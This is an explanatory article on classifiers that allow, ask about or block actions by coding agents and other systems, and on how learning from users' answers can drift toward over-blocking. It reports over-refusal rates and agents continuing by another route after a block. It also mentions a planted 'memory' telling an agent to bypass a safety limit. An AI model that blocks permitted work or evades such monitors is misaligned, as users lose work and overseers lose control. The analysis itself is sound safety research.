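# Learning user preferences from deferred human decisions: feedback loops and the drift toward conservative behaviour in deployed classifiers

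## Classifiers that sometimes ask a person

A deferring classifier is a program that decides clear cases by itself and passes doubtful ones to a person. Banks use them to screen card payments, and social platforms use them to moderate posts. In 2026, makers of coding agents (AI programs that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer) also began using them to replace constant requests for permission. Some deferring classifiers also learn from the answers people give them. Because they get answers about only some of their cases, they can become stricter over time without anyone having chosen that.

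Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, used to stop for the user's approval before many of its actions. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes an alternative in which a language model reviews every action that the user's own rules do not cover. For example, the model lets the agent add a line to a project's changelog, but it blocks a command to switch off git hooks (scripts that run automatic checks on code) and gives a reason. If the model cannot decide, Kiro asks the user. In one week of internal use, the model settled about 97% of its cases without the user, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%.

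### Scores and thresholds

Underneath the three outcomes there is usually one number. The classifier turns a description of the case into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the case is fine to let through: that the user would approve the command, say, or that the payment is genuine. Two cut-offs turn the score into a decision. Above the allow threshold the classifier allows the case, below the block threshold it blocks it, and in the ask band between them it asks. With thresholds at 0.40 and 0.95, a command that scores 0.98 runs, one that scores 0.70 becomes a question, and one that scores 0.20 stops. (Plenty of real systems turn the scale round, so that a high score means danger. Nothing depends on it.)

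Language-model reviewers fit this description a little less well because they give their verdicts in words, but Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) still obtain a score from one in *SAFETY SENTRY*. They trained a small language model to choose between execute, ask and refuse, and they read off the probability of each decision. If refuse is the most likely, the action does not run. Otherwise, the score is the probability of execute divided by the combined probability of execute and ask. The action runs if the score is above an adjustable threshold, and otherwise the system asks a person.

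### False blocks and false allows

A classifier can make a false block, stopping a case that was harmless or that the person would have approved, or a false allow, letting through one that was harmful or that the person would have refused. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the rates of both errors for the classifier that reviews actions in Anthropic's coding agent. A quick filter, instructed to err toward blocking, flags actions, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged ones. Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 dangerous actions that the agent had actually attempted. The table converts the rates into rounded counts and treats all 10,000 actions from employees' sessions as harmless.

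| | Harmless, allowed | Harmless, blocked (false block) | Dangerous, allowed (false allow) | Dangerous, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 9,150 | 850 | 3 | 49 |
| Both stages | 9,960 | 40 | 9 | 43 |

The slower pass can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so adding it works much like loosening the block threshold. It removes about 810 false blocks and adds about six false allows. This trade-off arises because the scores of harmless and dangerous actions overlap. Moving the threshold within that overlap to catch more dangerous actions also blocks harmless ones with similar scores. Reducing both errors at once requires better scores, which can come from a better model or more information about the case.

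The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected the dangerous and harmless actions separately, so the table does not show how common each is in deployment. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, the full classifier would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000. Most of its blocks would then be false, even though it blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions.

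Letting a classifier ask a person introduces two kinds of error, which Chen and colleagues measure. The over-ask rate is how often a system asks about an action it should have run, and the under-ask rate is how often it runs an action it should have asked about. DeepSeek-V3, one of the general-purpose models they compared, asked needlessly in only 3.7% of cases but ran more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about.

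### When a question is worth its cost

Asking a person takes up their time, and a better model might not need to ask. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that can decline to decide, distinguishes two reasons for declining. The case may be unlike anything in the training data, or it may be ambiguous. More data does not always resolve ambiguity, because the input may lack information the decision depends on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives an example. Whether an agent may safely delete all the .tmp files in a project depends on how the user works, which the user knows but the agent cannot tell from the command alone.

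The standard rule for when a classifier should ask a person comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machine recognition of characters in the 1950s. Suppose a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1 and a question a penalty of *c*, and let *p* be the probability that the case is fine. Allowing the case then has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, and blocking it has an expected penalty of *p*. Chow's rule is to ask when both exceed *c*, which happens when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the classifier decides one way when *p* is above 0.8, the other way when *p* is below 0.2, and defers in between. If *c* is 0.5 or more, the classifier never asks, because even a random guess has an expected penalty no greater than *c*. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes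 how Chow also solved the case where the penalty for a question is unknown but reviewers can handle only a limited number of them.

In practice the two errors rarely cost the same. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives the thresholds for a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20 and refusing a clear one costs 4. A question costs 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe, because a person who insists may talk the robot into it. For an instruction that is either clear or unsafe, the expected costs come out like this:

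| Probability that the instruction is clear | Allow | Ask | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.60 | 1.03 | 3.88 | allow |
| 0.90 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 3.60 | ask |
| 0.30 | 14.00 | 1.70 | 1.20 | block |

In the middle row, for instance, allowing costs 0.10 × 20 = 2, while asking costs 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.1. The allow threshold is 18/19, or about 0.95, and the block threshold is 2/5. So a robot that is 94% sure an instruction is clear should still ask. The cost table requires this even if the robot seems fussy, so a high rate of questions is not by itself evidence of a fault.

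The width of the ask band depends heavily on the cost of errors. In *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, Tortorella (2000) trained a small neural network to detect diabetes and held the cost of deferring at 12.5 units. When a missed case cost 50 and a false alarm 25, deferring was never worthwhile. Doubling both costs produced a narrow band, from 0.20 to 0.25. At eight times the original costs, the band ran from 0.10 to 0.90, and the network deferred on 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones.

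The penalty assigned to asking a question matters just as much, and someone has to choose it. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an email assistant that estimates how likely the user is to want to schedule a meeting, then does nothing, asks, or opens the calendar. Expected utility determines the two thresholds between these choices. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. In recent work on AI agents, the penalty for asking is explicit. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) subtracts a penalty for using the user's attention from the agent's task reward. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that can either search for an answer itself or ask and incur a penalty. The best policy is to ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after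 six if it is 60.

All of this assumes that the person answers correctly and that the score is a true probability. The second assumption can fail. Derner also tried gates that took their confidence only from a vote among ten sampled answers, a crude measure because the vote is often unanimous. For two of six model configurations, such a gate never executed a clear instruction, even though the costs were the same as for the gates that worked. A shift in the scores can therefore change how strict a system is even if its thresholds stay the same.

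### More questions or more blocks

People call a system "more restrictive" both when it asks more often and when it blocks more often, but one can rise while the other falls. If the penalty for asking a question doubles in Derner's example, the ask band shrinks from 0.40–0.95 to 0.67–0.89. The robot asks less often, but it now refuses every instruction that scores between 0.40 and 0.67, which it used to ask about. If the penalty triples instead, the ask band disappears, and the robot executes instructions that score above 0.83 and refuses the rest.

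Designers have also handled questions and refusals differently. In Chen and colleagues' system, raising the adjustable threshold turns some executions into questions and leaves the refusals unchanged. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to check in with its developer. The lowest scores trigger a question, and only explicit hard constraints can block an action. Shukla and colleagues defend leaning toward asking by arguing that a needless check-in takes "two seconds of developer time", while a missed one can let an unreviewed change through. If the agent's learned scores drift downward, the developer is interrupted more often, but the agent can still do anything the developer will agree to.

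Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, mainly allows or blocks actions. It is now standard for most individual subscribers (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user directly, and the system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's reviewer for its Codex agent works similarly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative flow of 10,000 actions, of which the reviewer denies seven. The agent continues by another route in four of those cases and asks the user in the other three.

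Because of this difference, a system that learns from developers' decisions will usually get evidence when it asks too much, but often won't when it blocks too much. A developer who says yes forty times in a row has given good evidence that the system asks too much. When the agent works around a block, the system gets no evidence about whether the developer would have minded the blocked action.

### Learning what someone wants, and learning what is harmful

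The answers can also differ in whether they express a preference or a judgment about a fact. When a developer approves the deletion of some files, the classifier can learn what this developer permits, and the developer is the authority on that, provided they read the prompt. When a reviewer at a bank approves a payment, the reviewer is guessing whether the cardholder made it, and can be wrong. Permission systems mostly learn preferences, fraud screening learns about harm, and content moderation mixes the two, since a platform's rules are partly about injury to others and partly about what the platform and its users want to see.

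Permission systems also combine judgements about harm with judgements about what the user wants. Chen and colleagues designed their training data to separate whether an action is harmful in itself from whether it suits this user. The same action can have one label for a cautious user who wants to confirm anything irreversible and another for a permissive user who has approved routine work in advance. Refusals are meant to hold whatever the user intends, so the data also includes profiles in which a planted "memory" tells the agent to bypass a safety limit. Anthropic's classifier has a similar split. It mainly judges whether the user authorised an action, and in most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader consent than it was. But it should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside party, even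 on request.

Conservative drift is a rise over time in blocking or asking that changes in the cases, the users' wishes or the stated policy don't explain. Whether a classifier is too strict depends on what it is meant to learn. If it is learning a user's preferences, the standard is what the user would have said, and a rise in questions may only mean that the user has become more careful. If it is learning to predict harm, the standard is what would have happened had the case gone through. Suppose a classifier starts with sensible thresholds, and its developers keep updating it on people's approvals and denials. This feedback covers the cases it asked about, but rarely the ones it blocked. Where will its thresholds settle after many such updates?

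## How a system learns from approvals and denials

Most designs that learn from approvals and denials keep the thresholds fixed and adjust the scores. A command that scored 0.30 last week may score 0.50 today because the developer has since approved several like it. The learning method determines how much one approval or denial changes a score and which other commands' scores change with it.

Few AI agents learn this way yet. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposals for permission systems that adapt to the individual user. Only one predicts new decisions from the user's past ones. Two others turn each answer into a fixed rule.

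### Copying the nearest examples

The idea is older than language models. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Laboratory built assistants for email and calendars that learned by watching their users. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes an assistant that stores every situation along with what the user did in it. For an email, the situation includes the sender, the recipients and the keywords in the subject line. When a new message arrives, the assistant finds, say, the five most similar stored situations and predicts an action based on what the user did in them. When measuring similarity, it gives more weight to features that have predicted the user's actions well.

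The assistant also computes its confidence, which is high when the closest examples agree and low when an example of a different action lies nearby. Above a "tell-me" threshold, the assistant suggests the action. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and lists what it did in a report. Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they can require more confidence before the assistant does something that is hard to undo.

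Below the tell-me threshold, the assistant does nothing and the user handles the message as usual. The assistant observes what the user does, so it learns the right answer even when it had nothing to suggest. A permission system can't learn this way from a command it has blocked.

Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar assistants on several months' worth of meeting problems with simulated users. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected real users to be less consistent and the learning to take longer.

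### Adjusting weights after each decision

Hedwig, the coding agent that learns when to check in with its developer, condenses the developer's history into a small set of weights. Shukla and colleagues describe each proposed action by 13 features. These include the size of the edit, how much of the code it could affect, how risky that type of change is, whether it touches security-sensitive files, how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions, and how confident the coding model is. A logistic regression multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

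*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Actions that score above 0.90 run silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also run, but Hedwig flags them for the developer to inspect afterwards. Hedwig asks the developer before running any action that scores below 0.20.

A new classifier would have no basis for its first scores, so Shukla and colleagues give it a "warm start" by training it on synthetic examples that reflect engineers' assumptions about risk. After that, it takes one step of gradient descent each time the developer makes a decision. For logistic regression the standard step is:

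new *w* = old *w* + *η* (*y* − *p*) *x*

Here *y* is 1 if the developer approved and 0 if they denied, and the learning rate *η* controls the size of the step. The term *y* − *p* measures how wrong the prediction was, so an approval changes almost nothing when *p* was already close to 1 and a lot when *p* was close to 0.

Shukla and colleagues give no learning rate, so suppose it is 0.1. The agent wants to change a public interface, and only two of the action's features differ from their averages. The risk of the change type is 1.5, with a weight of −2, and the model's confidence is 1, with a weight of 1. The total is −2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = −2, which gives a score of 0.12, so Hedwig asks the developer. If the developer approves, the prediction was off by 0.88. The weight on risk rises by 0.1 × 0.88 × 1.5, or 0.13, to −1.87, and the weight on confidence rises by 0.09 to 1.09. The same action now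 scores 0.15. After two more approvals it scores 0.24, and Hedwig no longer asks.

A denial would have lowered the score only slightly, from 0.119 to 0.115, because the prediction would have been off by only 0.12. When a low score triggers the question, an approval is further from the prediction than a denial, so it moves the weights much more. Over time, this favours fewer questions. The imbalance doesn't hold for every question, because explicit rules and planning milestones can also make Hedwig stop and ask about actions with high scores. If a developer denies an action that scored 0.90, the weights move about as much as they would after the approval of a low-scoring action.

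To test whether Hedwig adapts, Shukla and colleagues invented two developers. The cautious one denied all changes to interfaces, data models and configuration, and the permissive one approved 19 actions out of 20. They trained a fresh classifier for each developer, going through that developer's 20 decisions three times for a total of 60 training steps. Hedwig then completed two small programming tasks that involved 11 write operations. It checked in on six of the 11 after training on the cautious developer's decisions, and on four after training on the permissive developer's.

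A separate language model judged which check-ins each developer would have wanted. For the cautious developer, it selected four operations. Hedwig checked in on all four, for a recall of 1.00, and on two others, for a precision of 0.67. Claude Code, following written instructions that described the same developer, checked in on only two of the four. For the permissive developer, the judge model selected no operations. Claude Code made no check-ins, and Hedwig made four.

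The two histories therefore differ by only two check-ins, based on a single run of each condition with no real developers. The difference may not come from the learned weights, because a history with at least 90% approvals also switches on a fixed preference for fewer check-ins, and the permissive developer's history had 95%.

The weights that Shukla and colleagues report from a related exercise are also puzzling. Training on the cautious developer's decisions raised the weight on risky change types by 0.24, and training on the permissive developer's decisions lowered it by 0.33. Shukla and colleagues define a positive shift as one toward running without a check-in, so the cautious developer's denials seem to have made risky changes count less against an action. Either the sign is wrong for this feature or training shifted the effect of the denials to another feature, such as the count of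 earlier denials, whose weight fell by 0.27.

### Estimating a tolerance for risk

Hedwig's score doesn't show whether the developer tends to refuse an action or has never ruled on anything like it. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes a method that tracks both the likely answer and how much evidence supports it.

Ou assumes that the user has a tolerance for each action in each context, written *f*(*x*), which the system must infer from approvals and denials. A formula called the probit link turns this tolerance into a probability of approval, Φ(*f*), the share of a standard bell curve lying below *f*. A tolerance of 0 gives a 50% chance of approval, 1 gives 84%, 2 gives 98% and −1 gives 16%. Using a probability instead of a strict cut-off allows for people who don't always answer the same request the same way.

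A Gaussian process estimates the tolerance. It is a statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar values, with a function called the kernel defining how similar any two inputs are. For every action, including ones the user has never seen, the process produces a best estimate *μ* and a variance *σ*². The variance is small near actions the user has often ruled on and large far away from them. The predicted chance of approval depends on both:

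*p* = Φ(*μ* / √(1 + *σ*²))

Two actions can have the same best estimate, 2, but different predicted chances of approval. If the user has answered many questions about actions like the first, the variance of its estimate might be 0.1, which gives a predicted chance of 0.97. If the second is unfamiliar and has a variance of 3, the predicted chance is only 0.84. With a block threshold of 0.40 and an allow threshold of 0.95, the system allows the first and asks the user about the second. It also asks about a tool with no history, because the tool's starting estimate puts the chance of approval between the two thresholds.

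The kernel multiplies three similarities: between the actions, between their contexts, and between the times they came up. A large difference in any one of these makes an old answer nearly irrelevant. The similarity in time decays exponentially, so recent answers count for more. Ou includes time because people tend to start a project cautiously and relax as they come to trust the agent.

No public dataset records one person's approvals and denials through a project, so Ou tested the method on a simulated supervisor. The simulation combined 18 tools with eight levels of sensitivity and seven kinds of task. The supervisor's trust grew over time and then changed abruptly at the 750th of 1,500 decisions. After a learning phase of 560 decisions, Ou tuned the thresholds on the next 490 while capping the rate of false allows. On those 490, the system handled 68% of actions by itself, with 97.3%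 accuracy and a false-allow rate of 2.4%. On the final 450, it handled 64% by itself, with 99.7% accuracy.

For comparison, Ou ran a version that learned about each tool separately, so it couldn't apply an answer about one tool to another. During the tuning phase, this version decided every case itself but was only 69% accurate. Its false-allow rate was 2.7%, about the same as the full system's, so nearly all of its mistakes must have been false blocks. Generalising from similar cases made the system much less restrictive without making it noticeably less safe.

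The gain also appeared on a single action, writing a file to a test directory. Ou never let the system ask about this action, but it made the right decision 98.7% of the time by extrapolating from similar tools and targets. The version without generalisation averaged 66.7% across six runs, and the spread is consistent with four runs being entirely right and two entirely wrong.

Ou counts 508 questions over the last two phases, compared with 940 if the system had asked about everything. The shares of cases in which it asked, 32% and 36%, would imply only about 315, and Ou does not explain the gap. Either figure is a substantial reduction, but Ou's target was to ask about 10–15% of actions, and the simulated system asked about roughly a third of them. One likely reason is that its probabilities for unfamiliar actions were too far from 0 and 1, which keeps cases in the ask band even when the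 supervisor's answer is predictable. The system also learned no more from questions inside the ask band than it would have from the same number of randomly chosen questions.

These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated supervisor answers by the same probit formula that the system assumes, although the system still has to learn how the supervisor's trust changes. A real person might approve an action on Friday that they would have refused on Monday, for reasons that no feature of the action captures.

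### Borrowing other people's answers

A system learns slowly from one person's answers at first because it has few of them. It can make up for this by also using similar people's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the narrower decision of whether an agent may share a piece of personal data with a tool.

In one study, 205 people in the United States were asked to train an imaginary personal assistant. A participant might see a request to book a flight and decide whether the assistant could give the booking tool their passport details. Participants could choose from four answers: always share, share but ask again next time, don't share but ask again next time, and never share. In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need.

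Wu and colleagues then combined two ways of predicting the answers. The first, in-context learning, puts examples into a language model's prompt instead of retraining the model. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini a participant's earlier decisions, some demographic details and stated attitudes to privacy, and asked it to predict the next decision and rate its confidence. The second, collaborative filtering, is the technique shops use to recommend products. It places users and requests in a shared mathematical space according to who allowed what, so that people with similar histories are close together and get similar predictions. The combined system adds the filter's most confident predictions to the language model's prompt as recommendations. Adding the less confident ones made the system perform worse.

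The combined system agreed with participants 85.1% of the time, compared with 84.4% for in-context learning alone and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone. When Wu and colleagues accepted only the combined system's high-confidence predictions, agreement rose to 94.4%, but these predictions covered just 25.9% of requests. A deployed assistant would have to ask the user about the other 74.1%. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better on high-confidence predictions, with 95.8% agreement on 27.3% of requests, but it can't handle types of data it has never seen.

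The system was much more accurate when it had the user's personal history. Without that history, it was right 66.9% of the time. A program that always answered yes would have done better, because participants allowed 69% of the requests in the dataset. With decisions from one to four of the user's queries, accuracy rose to 77.7%.

Even the 85.1% accuracy was measured on the easier part of the problem, because Wu and colleagues trained and tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers. For data that a task needed, these made up about 45% of answers on average, and in the rest participants wanted the assistant to ask again. The figure therefore doesn't measure accuracy on requests that people were still undecided about, which an assistant in daily use would also face.

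The system refused 14.8% of what participants would have allowed and allowed 15.2% of what they would have refused. Because participants said yes more than twice as often as no, these similar rates produced roughly 780 false blocks and 350 false allows among 7,563 decisions. The false blocks were concentrated in sensitive subjects. In finance, the system refused 28.3% of the requests that participants would have allowed, and for payment details it refused 87.5%. People disagreed with one another about these kinds of data, which makes one person's answer hard to infer from someone else's.

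### What one denial does to similar cases

A developer who refuses to let an agent delete one database table doesn't want to have to refuse again for each of the others. A system that learns from denials has to apply them to similar cases, and designs differ in which cases they treat as similar.

In Maes and Kozierok's assistant, a correction becomes one more stored example. It can affect what the assistant does in a new situation only if it is among the few examples nearest to that situation, and the others can still outweigh it. When the memory is full, the assistant deletes its oldest example, so a correction that the user regrets eventually disappears.

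Hedwig's weights apply to the whole repository. If the developer denies a risky interface change, every other action with the same features gets a lower score, including changes to files the developer has never discussed. The denial also adds to the count of earlier denials for similar actions, which is one of the 13 features. The weights carry over to later sessions. But a low score only triggers a question, so the developer can approve the next such change and move the weights back.

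In Ou's design, a low score can block an action. In one of Ou's examples, a user denies the database command DROP, which deletes a table, and the system also becomes more cautious about TRUNCATE, which empties a table. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose the system has no history, every action starts with a 50% chance of approval (a tolerance with mean 0 and variance 1), and the thresholds are again 0.40 and 0.95. If *s* is the similarity between the denied action and another one, the other action's chance of approval after a single denial is 1/2 − arcsin(*s*/2)/π.

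| Action | Similarity to the denied command | Chance of approval after one denial | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP again | 1.0 | 0.33 | block |
| TRUNCATE | 0.8 | 0.37 | block |
| A more distant database command | 0.4 | 0.44 | ask |
| An unrelated action | 0 | 0.50 | ask |

A single denial blocks TRUNCATE, even though the user has never approved or denied it. Approvals work much more slowly. If the system learns about an action only from answers about that same action, it takes 19 approvals in a row to get above 0.95. The learning formula treats approvals and denials alike, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the thresholds. The block threshold is much closer to the starting point than the approval threshold is. With a block threshold of 0.20, the system would stop asking about DROP only after four denials.

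In Wu and colleagues' system, a denial becomes a line in the language model's prompt. No formula determines how broadly the model applies it, so the model may treat it as evidence about one kind of data, one tool or the user's general attitude. One participant was mostly willing to share data for travel, health and smart-home tasks but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social ones. The system predicted this person's decisions correctly only 49% of the time, and Wu and colleagues suspect that it applied the pattern from one group of tasks to the other.

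One person's denials can also affect decisions for other users in this design, because the collaborative filter uses them to make recommendations for people with similar histories. The language model tended to follow these recommendations even when they were wrong. Wu and colleagues could count such errors because participants had answered every request tested, including those the system would have refused.

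## What the record of decisions leaves out

A deployed classifier doesn't have such a complete set of answers, because it usually gets answers only on the cases it asks people about. During Kiro's week of internal use, a system learning from users' answers would have received them on only one case in fifty. Whether the missing answers distort what a system learns depends on which ones are missing and how the system uses the ones it has.

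### Feedback after one kind of decision

Learning theorists study a simpler version of this problem, called apple tasting. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) describes a learner that accepts or rejects one instance at a time and gets feedback only when it accepts. Someone who sorts apples and tastes only the ones they accept will discover the bad apples among them, but will never find out that an apple they threw away was good.

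Feedback is one-sided when the true outcome becomes known after one kind of decision but not the other. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) gives lending, hiring and college admissions as examples, and distinguishes this problem from the better-known bandit problem, in which a learner always sees the payoff of the action it took. A bank that grants a loan learns how the loan turned out, and therefore whether refusing would have been better, but a bank that refuses learns neither.

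One-sided feedback makes learning harder but not impossible. Suppose some rule in a known family sorts the apples perfectly. A learner that is always told the right answer can then keep its total mistakes below a fixed limit, however many apples it sees. For apple tasting, *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves a limit that grows with the number of apples *T*, roughly as √(*T* log *T*), so a hundred times as many apples allow a little over ten times as many mistakes. The learner has to taste some apples it predicts are bad, or it will never find the good ones it was wrong about. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) explain in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that Helmbold and colleagues' method randomly changes some rejections to acceptances, and does so less often over time.

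### Selective labels

The same gap appears in records of other people's decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues, who helped define the problem in 2017, used the example of bail. A judge releases some defendants before trial and detains others. The court later learns whether a released defendant committed another offence, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Anyone who trains a model on the court's records therefore has selective labels, meaning outcomes that exist only for the defendants a judge released.

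De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe the problem with two probabilities. The court wants P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of outcome *Y* for a person with characteristics *X*. The records supply P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of that outcome for a person with the same characteristics whom a judge released. If judges release the people they consider reliable, the second probability will make defendants in general look safer than they are.

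Testing a new model has the same problem as training one. D’Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the test data come from the decision system the model is supposed to improve.

### A log with both ends missing

In apple tasting and bail decisions, the record lacks feedback for one of the two possible decisions. A log of deferred cases lacks it at both ends, because the user answers only cases in the ask band. The classifier therefore gets no feedback on the actions it rates safest or those it rates worst.

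The gaps are sometimes partly filled, because a user may interrupt an action that ran or complain about one that the classifier blocked. When the classifier is predicting harm, the outcome of an allowed case often becomes known later, as when a loan defaults, and the log then looks more like the apple taster's. But a classifier that learns what a user would permit gets no such delayed feedback. If a command runs and the user never notices, their silence is poor evidence that they would have agreed to it.

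The remaining answers can badly misrepresent the user. Suppose a coding agent proposes 10,000 actions and the classifier blocks none of them.

| | Actions | Users would approve | Approval rate | Answers in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran without a question | 9,000 | 8,910 | 99% | none |
| Asked about | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 1,000 |
| All actions | 10,000 | 9,510 | 95.1% | 1,000 |

Users would approve 95.1% of everything the agent does, but the approval rate in the log is 60%. A logistic regression adds up its total *z* in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so log-odds show how large that gap is for a classifier. In log-odds, 95.1% is 2.97 and 60% is 0.41, a fall of about 2.6.

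Suppose users' preferences stay the same, but an engineer mistakes 60% for the true approval rate and applies the standard adjustment for a changed base rate, which shifts every score by the same amount in log-odds. The score of an action that users approve 99% of the time would drop to 0.88. With thresholds of 0.40 and 0.95, the classifier would ask the user about it instead of silently approving it. The score of an action that users approve 80% of the time would drop to 0.24, and the classifier would block it.

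The log understates the approval rate here because users would approve most of the missing cases. If the classifier had instead blocked the other 9,000 actions, and users would have approved only 5% of them, the true approval rate would be 10.5%, but the rate in the log would still be 60%. The same upward adjustment would then make the classifier much too lenient.

### When the gap does no harm

The 60% figure is accurate for the actions that users saw. It misleads only when a system applies it to actions they did not see, which the system can often avoid.

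A classifier uses an action's features to decide whether to ask the user. If it later learns from the same features, the actions it asked about are typical of all actions with those features, so P(approve | features, asked) equals P(approve | features). For example, if users approve 60% of requests to install a new software package and the classifier asks about every one, its estimate for package installations will correctly settle at 60%. Answers about reading files would not change that estimate, however many there were.

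A well-specified model, meaning one that can represent the true relationship between features and approval, can apply what it learns in the ask band to cases at either end. If approval follows a logistic curve, enough answers from the middle will determine the whole curve. But the model has to keep receiving answers. Jiang and colleagues prove that a well-specified model can stay wrong if an unlucky early estimate stops it from collecting the answers that would correct it.

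Raw approval rates have no such protection, and some systems use them. Hedwig, for example, switches on a preference for fewer check-ins when a user's history has at least 90% approvals. A developer who would approve 95.1% of all actions would pass that test if the agent had asked about everything. Once the agent runs the 9,000 easy actions by itself, the same developer's logged approval rate is 60%, and they fail. The logged rate falls as the classifier gets better at not asking about actions people would approve. A company tracking that rate could easily mistake the drop from 95% to 60% for users becoming more cautious.

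### A model that cannot fit both groups

Misspecified models can go wrong even when they condition on every feature. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of allowed models permits. The paper is about models that change the population they make predictions about, but the proof of this result (Proposition 3.1) uses a population that never changes.

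In lending terms, the proof has two kinds of applicant, coded *x* = −1 and *x* = 1. Nine in ten are of the first kind, and all applicants would repay. The model has one parameter, *θ*, which ranges from 0 to *B*. The model estimates the chance of repayment as 1 / (1 + e^(−*θx*)), and the lender accepts anyone for whom *θx* is at least 0. With only one parameter, the model cannot give both kinds a high chance of repayment, because raising the estimate for one kind lowers it for the other by the same amount.

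If the lender could see how every applicant would have behaved, the training loss would be

0.9 ln(1 + e^*θ*) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(−*θ*))

The first term, the penalty for underrating the large group, grows with *θ*, while the second, the penalty for underrating the small group, shrinks. The first always outweighs the second, so the best choice is *θ* = 0. That model forecasts poorly, since it gives everyone a 50% chance, but it correctly accepts every applicant.

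Suppose instead that the lender starts with *θ* = 0.1. Applicants of the first kind score −0.1, so the lender rejects them and sees no repayments from them. The record contains only the second kind, all of whom repaid. Only the second term of the loss is left, and raising *θ* all the way to *B* minimises it. If *B* is 5, the retrained model gives the accepted kind a 99.3% chance of repaying and the rejected kind 0.7%. One round of retraining has turned a slight preference into near-certainty that nine-tenths of the applicants would not repay, and further rounds will not change *θ*.

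This worst case was built to show that no general guarantee exists, and it doesn't measure how often real lenders or coding agents come close to it. In practice, the feature to look for is coupling between groups, where evidence about one group changes the predictions for another that the system never observes. Because a single weight on risk applies to every file in the repository, Hedwig's 13 weights couple actions in a similar way, though far less rigidly. Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a cautious form of retraining that limits the damage, which is one of several possible corrections.

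### Why the usual corrections need some answers everywhere

Statisticians have long had methods for samples that leave some people out. The most common is inverse-probability weighting, in which a case that had a one-in-ten chance of getting into the sample counts ten times. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that such methods assume every case had some chance of getting in. Selective labels often break that assumption because the cases people find easiest to refuse never receive a label, and weighting can't make up for a group with no members in the sample. In New Hampshire, for instance, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail.

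A deferring classifier with fixed thresholds violates the assumption completely. In the example of 10,000 actions, the 1,000 in the ask band had a 100% chance of producing an answer, and the other 9,000 had no chance. Weighting the answers would therefore leave the approval rate at exactly 60%. Any conclusion about the other 9,000 actions is an extrapolation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues examined how well extrapolation works on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the county knows whether a child went into care within two years only if it investigated the report. The dataset held 83,311 reports about 47,305 children, with more than 800 variables for each report. They trained one model to predict the workers' decisions and another to predict placement in care from the investigated cases alone. On the real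 data, the two models were reasonably consistent. The placement model gave low risks to the reports that workers would confidently have dismissed, although it had learned nothing directly about them.

They then altered the data so that only cases with more than a 90% predicted chance of investigation counted as investigated, and they treated all the others as harmless. A model trained on the investigated cases had seen only suspicious reports, so it overstated the risk of those that workers would confidently, and in this version correctly, have dismissed. The problem showed up only when the test set included the dismissed cases as well as the investigated ones. A permission classifier that learns only from doubtful commands could make the same mistake about routine ones.

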